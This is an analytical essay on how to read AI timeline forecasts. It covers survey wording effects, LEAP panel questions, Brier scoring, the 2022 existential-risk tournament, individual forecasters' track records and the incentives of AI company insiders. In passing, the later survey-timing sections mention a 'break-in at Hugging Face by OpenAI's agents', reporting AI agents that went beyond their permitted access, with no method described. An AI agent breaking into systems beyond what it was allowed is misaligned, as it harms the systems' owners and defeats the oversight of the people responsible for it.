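An occupation is normally a bundle of tasks. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, let alone 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to the HLMI question, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, are told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs like jury service, where being human matters in itself. Differences between the respondents are also an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts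 assigns question variants at random.

The researchers who ran the survey don't know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the two questions. The HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the occupations question did not. The occupations question also came after a series of questions about particular jobs. And some respondents may think that a job is more than the sum of its tasks.

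The series of questions about jobs seems the most promising explanation. It is easy to give a date for "every task" without imagining anything in particular. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does all day will have several obstacles in mind. The condition about science probably matters less, since respondents would have to see a very large chance of war or collapse for it to add 69 years. But this is a guess, and AI Impacts could test it by asking about the jobs before the HLMI question.

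AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results reports that the two questions have always produced very different answers. The gap was about 104 years in 2022, and Portfolio gives it as 56 years in the latest edition, where the date was 2098 for all occupations and 2042 for the other question. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers has picked one of two questions that seem to mean nearly the same thing, and someone who wanted to sound skeptical could quote 2098 from the same survey.

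Wording probably matters so much partly because many respondents have no settled view. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, gives the median answers for full automation of labor as a 10 percent chance within 50 years, 50 percent within 100 and 90 percent within 200. Such round numbers look like quick guesses. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates.

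The dates also depend on the statistical method. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. The combined curve crosses 50 percent in 2047. It reaches 10 percent by 2027, which newspapers mentioned less often. Tom Adamczewski has since redone the analysis. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report, which comes with open-source code so others can try different methods on the data.

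Answers about risk are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power. But when other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, Portfolio reports, only 3 percent named existential risk. These results are compatible, since a person can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still name misinformation first because it is already here.

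### Predictions about what the panel will think

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys have a different wording problem. There is no agreed test for whether AGI exists, so the institute often asks its panelists to predict what the panel itself will say in the future. This gives each question a definite answer but makes the results easy to misreport, as the institute did in its own first report.

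The Forecasting Research Institute's report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress was 23 percent, and the institute mistakenly presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal helped bring the mistake to light. The institute then corrected both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment under the post.

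The two meanings can give very different numbers. An expert who is certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel will call progress rapid sees no chance that a majority will. Another expert might see a 46 percent chance that half the panel will say so and a 54 percent chance that nobody will. His expected share is also 23 percent, since half of 46 is 23. So an expected share of 23 percent is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to almost 46 percent.

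Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described AI close to AGI. The complaint is partly justified, because panelists who expected even less progress could only choose "slow". But it exaggerates how capable the scenario's AI is, since the factory robots in it do repetitive work that needs little adaptability.

The question behind the 2050 date avoids the first mistake. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. The answers are ordinary probabilities of an event that the institute can check. But a majority may take years to agree. In the Cybernews survey, 22 percent of researchers said that AGI already existed, under a definition that required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If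 the first experts recognize AGI years before the typical expert does, a forecast of when most will agree will be later than a forecast of when AGI arrives.

This may partly explain why LEAP's date is later than the HLMI date. LEAP's definition also refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", and AI Impacts has found that people give much later dates when they think about occupations. The two organizations also survey different kinds of people. Nobody has tested how much each of these factors matters, so the eight-year difference is not evidence that experts became more skeptical between December 2024 and the spring of 2026.

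Asking the same people twice is a better way to find out whether experts are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with LEAP, comparing the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and eighth waves. The ratings used a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest, and most people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but a change in who responded can't explain them.

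### A headline beside the question

A short summary can leave out a lot. One example is a heading in the institute's own post on the eighth wave, which states that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100 and gives a median forecast of 2050.

| What the heading suggests | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| The experts are people who build AI | The panel includes economists and policy researchers |
| AGI will exist | More than half of the panel will agree that it exists |
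| AGI is AI about as good as people | It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks |
| Any such system would count | It must be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| The chance of AGI by 2050 is 50 percent | The chance is 50 percent only if the panel agrees before 2100 |

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that a commercial AI outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable price. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

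The institute states the question correctly in the text below the heading. But a footnote to the same post defines AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a considerably higher standard than the 90th percentile. When definitions conflict like this, the wording that panelists saw is the one that counts.

This question doesn't mention superintelligence, and AI Impacts' headline dates aren't about it either. The closest question in the first AI Impacts survey was about whether AI progress would speed itself up after machines took over research. Of the respondents, 29 percent thought this argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and 50 percent thought it was unlikely to be. Those answers are now ten years old. Cybernews asked about superintelligence directly in October. Six percent of its respondents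 said it already existed, 21 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25 years.

### Doubt about a method is not a date

Skeptics often cite a survey that the AAAI published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

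The question was about a method and had no forecast date. A respondent could doubt that larger versions of the AI of the time would be enough, but expect someone to find the missing idea within three years. That person would count as a doubter in this survey while believing in early AGI. Yann LeCun's position, described earlier, is a milder version of that combination. Field's survey had a similar question about existing methods, also without a forecast date.

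The Cybernews results show that such people are common. In that survey, 52 percent said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, but 66 percent said it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those figures add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents gave both answers. They seem to think the breakthrough is coming soon.

The AAAI figure is best treated as a record of past opinion. Respondents were judging the approaches they knew by early 2025, and what counts as a "current approach" changes whenever a laboratory adopts a new training method. The figure is still good evidence that most of the researchers who answered then did not believe that more computing power and data alone would produce AGI. Only a new survey could show whether they would say the same about the systems of late 2026.

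### When people answered

Researchers answered the most recent AI Impacts survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results 21 months later. The answers therefore predate the widely debated *AI 2027* scenario and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Newspapers reported the survey that autumn, amid warnings from laboratory staff. Some reports gave the date of the answers, including Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on insiders who fear extinction.

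Portfolio also mentioned the delay but said it didn't make the data less significant. That is fair for Portfolio's point that researchers had been worried for years, but wrong for a forecast date, which can move a lot in two years. The HLMI date moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, and another five in the 14 months after that. If it had kept moving at that last, slower rate, it would have reached about 2033 by December 2026. This is only an illustration, since the date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022 and may have stalled again since 2024.

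Later publications can make old answers look new. The review of AGI forecasting mentioned above appeared in April 2026 and still gave the 2023 edition's 2047 as its survey median, because AI Impacts had not yet released anything newer. A journal also published the paper on the 2023 edition more than a year after AI Impacts had made the results public, so the article's date makes those opinions look much more recent than they are. The relevant date is when people filled in the questionnaire, which is usually in the methods section.

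LEAP publishes faster, but part of its eighth wave was out of date before the survey closed. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

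The AGI date comes from the same questionnaires. The ninth wave covered catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime, and the tenth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits such as longer lives. The panel answered them before both the Hugging Face break-in and METR's report on the pace of work at Anthropic. Someone who quotes 2050 in December 2026 is therefore reporting what the panel thought in the spring, before the news that led Lifland to move his median by about three years.

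Mathematics may turn out to be an even more extreme case. In the wave that closed in mid-September 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof that Alexandr Wang was reacting to holds up, the event happened about fourteen months after the survey.

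## How to check a forecaster's record

A survey counts every answer equally, whether or not the person giving it has been right before. A reader who wants to give more weight to people with good records has to look at forecasts that have resolved, meaning the event has happened or the deadline has passed. Superintelligence forecasts with early dates will resolve first. In a little over a year, everyone can check a forecast that it will arrive by the end of 2027. A forecast that it won't arrive before 2047 could turn out wrong at any time, but nobody can confirm it for two decades.

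### What can be scored

To score a forecast, a grader needs an event that outsiders can recognize, a deadline and preferably a probability, as in "There is a 70 percent chance that an AI will pass this exam by December." The forecast "AI will transform medicine" has none of these.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

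Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gave an event a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happened and 0.7², or 0.49, if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Squaring the difference rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Some organizers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different tournaments may not be comparable.

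Judging a forecast for 2047 by the forecaster's short-range record assumes that people who predict next year's test scores well will also predict the next twenty years well, and that the date of superintelligence depends on the trends that short-range questions measure. Both assumptions are doubtful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-range questions, partly because good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are also tidier than real ones. Organizers word them to leave little room for argument, and nobody has yet worded a question about superintelligence that precisely.

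### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test whether short-range accuracy can help us judge long-range forecasts. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams and revised their answers. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

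The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so on long-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard, but it can also reward them for predicting a mistake that others share.

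Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts by group. For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. For another, they estimated when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer exam and programming questions well, and quickly learn an old video game.

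| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median year for "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

In the last row, only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and nine answered the other one. The superforecasters' answers varied with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13 percent, under a definition that required either cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labor or an equally profound transformation. They had given a higher probability to Bostrom making his announcement by 2050.

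The experts were not a random sample either. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants and readers quoted figures from the full report. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51 percent compared with 19 percent. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about catastrophe.

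Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of discussion between the two sides changed few minds, and that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This makes it hard to use short-range accuracy to judge between the two sides, because if both expect much the same things over the next two years, the events of those years can't show which side is right.

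### What the accuracy check found

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
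|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score for that event is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.955, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.835. Lower is better, and both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

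The experts gave the event about 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did (8.6/2.3), a figure called the likelihood ratio. If this is the only evidence, a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide should now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79 percent.

If no AI had reached gold by the end of 2025, the superforecasters would have been ahead by only 0.977/0.914, or 1.07 to 1. It would take about twenty such results to cancel out the one that actually occurred. When people give small probabilities, one or two surprises can decide who has the better record. A group could be right to call twenty events unlikely and still look bad because a twenty-first happened.

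Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. This would be strong evidence if the rows were independent, but language models improved faster than people expected, and that probably explains most of each result. The four results together are therefore stronger evidence than one surprise but much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

The climate questions in the same tournament give another reason for caution. Both groups expected clean technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tons a year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was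 0.01 million. So the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they were more optimistic about technology in general and optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate for AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. So far, the tournament gives no evidence that the best short-range forecasters share a view about the end of the century.

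On AI benchmarks, though, superforecasters have underestimated progress more than once. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran an earlier contest on test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd did best. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. Two contests that covered the same few years and some of the same tests aren't much of a record, but they are enough to make a superforecaster's 1 percent for AGI by 2030 look too confident.

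### Individual records

Few people named in this debate have entered a forecasting tournament, so their records consist of the predictions they happened to write down. The table lists a well-known dated claim, or set of claims, from each of seven sources.

| Source | Claim | Direction of the misses | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021: a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | Both | Outsiders, and a later co-author |
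| AI Futures Project | April 2025: the 2025 part of *AI 2027* | Mostly too fast | Its authors |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018: dates for robots, AI, cars and spaceflight | Mostly too fast, by his own account | Brooks |
| Gary Marcus | 2025: no system will do more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of the year | Probably none | Bloggers |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016: AI will beat radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | Too fast | Journalists, and Hinton |
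| Dario Amodei | March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Too fast for the industry as a whole | Amodei, among others |
| Elon Musk | 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too fast | A blogger |

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Scott Alexander went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing "He got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda that didn't come. Alexander was introducing a scenario that he and Kokotajlo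 had written together, so he had a reason to be generous.

A more systematic attempt, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, gave each prediction a mark from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The difficulty mark matters because anyone can score well by predicting what is already common knowledge. The grader found the predictions "generally very impressive", but spent only about an hour grading them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

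Even with strict grading, this would be a very good record. But people started looking for the 2021 essay because its predictions had turned out well. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, and that person will get the attention. Far fewer than a thousand people were writing detailed AI scenarios in 2021, and the details were harder to guess than coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain all of Kokotajlo's success, though it may well explain some of it.

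His next scenario avoids this problem because it became famous before anyone could check its predictions. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the speed they had described. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but it was at most two months ahead. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

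The 65 percent depends on how the authors combined their numbers. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75 percent, but they averaged by category, which made their forecast look worse. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI can do was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on whether one uses their model or the graph they originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed all of this, and other graders should do the same.

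It is also unclear what the grade measures. A scenario is a single story without probabilities, so it has no Brier score. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they made the story detailed even though this made it somewhat less likely. Lifland's own median was later. The 65 percent therefore shows that the story ran too fast in its first year, but it isn't a fair score for every author. When the group applied that pace to the rest of the scenario and allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their earlier dates from November 2026 haven't resolved.

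### Redefined milestones

Brooks has kept the longest public record of anyone in the table. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

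Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he said that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 9 percent. He gets a point for this, but he would get the same point whether he had expected 5 percent or 28 percent. New technology usually arrives later than its promoters say, so a person who answers "not for ten years" to everything will do well on such a list. Still, his doubts were right more often than the predictions he disputed, which has some value when the people making those predictions run large companies.

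He has had to decide what counts as a correct prediction, and he has been harder on himself in some cases than in others. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But these models are deep learning, so a strict grader might mark him wrong. He also predicted that a conversational agent with long-term memory would be in use by 2025. He marked that prediction too optimistic, although chatbots had some memory features by then.

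Self-driving taxis are the hardest case. Brooks said that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032. To a passenger in San Francisco, Waymo already appears to do this. Brooks (2026) leaves the prediction open in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explaining that Waymo's remote staff step in when its cars get stuck, so the company hasn't delivered what the industry promised in 2018. That is a reasonable point about the technology, but it also means that Brooks, who has the most to lose, decides whether a product counts. In the same update, he accepts Waymo-style cars for his prediction about taxis in fifty cities, where the looser standard makes it harder for him to be right.

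In the update, he settles seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their deadlines, so none of the open ones has a date before 2030. None of them is about AGI. The closest are an AI with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse", which he doesn't expect before 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, which he doesn't expect before 2048. His record is good evidence about how slowly robots reach homes and streets, but weaker evidence about software that does research in a data center.

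Forecasters can guard against moving milestones by publishing their grading rules in advance. The *Predictions* page of the State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, lists 78 predictions since 2018, 69 of them graded, with a written reason for each verdict. It gives one hit rate that counts only full successes and another that gives half credit for near misses. The forecasters still grade their own predictions, but readers can dispute any single grade.

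### Vague claims

Marcus's best-known claim is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out eight months later, and his critics have mocked the title ever since. Marcus replies that language models still make things up, as he said they would. Neither side can prove its case, because the claim has no date and no measure of what counts as a wall. His more recent forecasts are much easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He was probably right, since the tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. The bet itself runs for another year.

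The grader of that collection marked Musk's claim "mostly false" but found it hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are so uneven. Musk's "probably" was also vague, since it could mean anything from 51 to 95 percent. The same collection contains a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Although his forecast sounds much wilder than the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad, his score is far better because he had left a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

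Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had a number and a deadline, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might write essentially all of it in a year. That October he said the 90 percent prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Most listeners presumably took him to mean code in general, and nobody has shown that AI wrote 90 percent of the world's code by September 2025.

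Hinton made a more specific prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. Software became good at finding particular problems in scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since Hinton's remark. He told the paper that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

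Hinton's mistake matters for forecasts about jobs because reading images is only part of what a radiologist does. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, do procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. But Hinton has also expected too little of AI. By his own account, he was too slow to see general AI coming. His record also includes backing neural networks for decades when most of the field had given up on them.

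### Older evidence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock encountered defenses like Hinton's in the largest study of this kind, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. When their forecasts failed, they often said that they had been right except for the timing, or that the event had almost happened. Many also misremembered their original forecasts as closer to the truth than they had been. A reader should therefore look up what a forecaster wrote at the time and not rely on anyone's later summary.

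Simple rules that extended past trends beat Tetlock's experts, as they later beat individuals in the 2022 tournament. Tetlock found that accuracy depended more on how people thought than on their politics or credentials. The experts he called "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. Famous experts were also less accurate than obscure ones, perhaps because television producers prefer guests who sound sure.

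It is hard to tell which AI experts are the foxes, and so whom to believe, because each side would call the other side hedgehogs. One side tends to return to the growth of computing power, and the other to the limits of language models.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true in every period, including among predictions whose dates had already passed. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

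A forecast of about twenty years is convenient for the forecaster because the date is close enough to be exciting but too far away to check soon. This is a good reason to distrust a round "twenty years from now" that comes without an argument, but it doesn't show that current forecasts are wrong. People who always say "twenty years" will eventually be right, and many proponents today give dates within five years, which is riskier for their reputations because those dates can be checked sooner.

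### Test scores and effects on the world

Readers can easily mistake a good record on AI benchmarks for a good record on AI in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, the forecasters predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were less accurate on the other three benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

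The same people, whom most people would call AI enthusiasts, were much less accurate about what happened outside the laboratories. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised even a bold forecast only to about $19 billion. They also overestimated public worry, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

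Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite mistake about AI revenue. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast annualized revenue of $100 billion by the middle of 2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this his clearest miss, since the best figure by that spring was about $60 billion. Commenters pointed out that he was off by less than a factor of two, and that his forecasts of AI ability and spending had held up well.

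In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Ege Erdil holds roughly that view, so correct forecasts of test scores are not evidence for or against his date of 2045.

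An experiment by METR shows how much AI's performance on tests can differ from its usefulness at work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before the results were known, economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent, and the programmers predicted 24 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

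All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they only had to predict the effect of existing tools. The trial also showed that testimony about AI can be unreliable, since people who had just used the tools for weeks couldn't tell whether they had helped. In a comment under its grading of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025 because METR hadn't yet published the result. That overestimate was partly why the scenario scored badly on how much AI speeds up research.

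Skeptics have quoted the slowdown many times since, often without its date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers were about 18 percent faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4 percent faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought both estimates were probably too low, because many programmers refused to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The much larger speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in November came from a different method and a single company.

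## How to weigh interests and inside knowledge

Anthropic's staff know best whether AI has sped up their research, and many own shares that gain value when investors believe it has. The company held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cited estimates that Dario Amodei's stake was worth about $20 billion and that around 2,800 employees could each hold at least $1 million in shares they have earned the right to keep. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* gives the total staff as 5,300.

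80,000 Hours sees the same problem with AI company leaders in general. They have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. But people who doubt AI rarely end up running AI companies, and those who do need to raise money. It would be a mistake to ignore these leaders just because they profit from AI, since they may have used models that nobody outside their companies has seen. That access doesn't make them neutral, though, so it isn't enough reason to believe them.

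### What a statement reveals about belief

A statement tells us what a speaker believes only so far as they would have said something else if they had believed something else. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain company head privately believes superintelligence is near. The company head then says in public that it is near. Perhaps he would say so 95 percent of the time if he believed it, and 60 percent of the time if he didn't, because his company needs capital. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

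P(believes it | says it) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40

The reader should therefore move only from 30 to about 40 percent. If the speaker would say so 90 percent of the time when she believed it and 10 percent of the time when she didn't, the same calculation would give about 79 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that how often she would say it without believing it (60 or 10 percent) matters far more than how often she would say it if she believed it (95 or 90 percent).

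A reader can discount most of what an interested person says in his own favor and still give his admissions full weight. If the company head said that superintelligence was not near, the reader's estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 5 percent, just as it would if the more candid speaker said so.

Some statements provide almost no evidence of the speaker's intentions. On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but a chief executive who didn't would say the same. Holding back a profitable model for six months would be much better evidence.

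Nobody can measure how often a speaker would say something they don't believe, but comparing what they tell different audiences can improve a guess. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares in the United States, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *AI #192* that its messaging to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Companies write an S-1 carefully because investors can sue over false statements in it. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list every risk they can think of, so a warning about superintelligence in an S-1 may reflect legal caution.

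Another way is to check whether the belief came before the interest or conflicts with it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety before they had a company whose shares they could sell. In May 2024, Yann LeCun advised students not to work on LLMs while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them. Money can't explain where either view came from, though it may make both harder to give up.

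### Sincere people can be wrong

A speaker's sincere belief can still be false, so it also matters how likely the speaker would be to believe in a near date if the true date were far away. Someone who founded an AI laboratory would be quite likely to, since a person who thought superintelligence was fifty years off would probably have started some other business.

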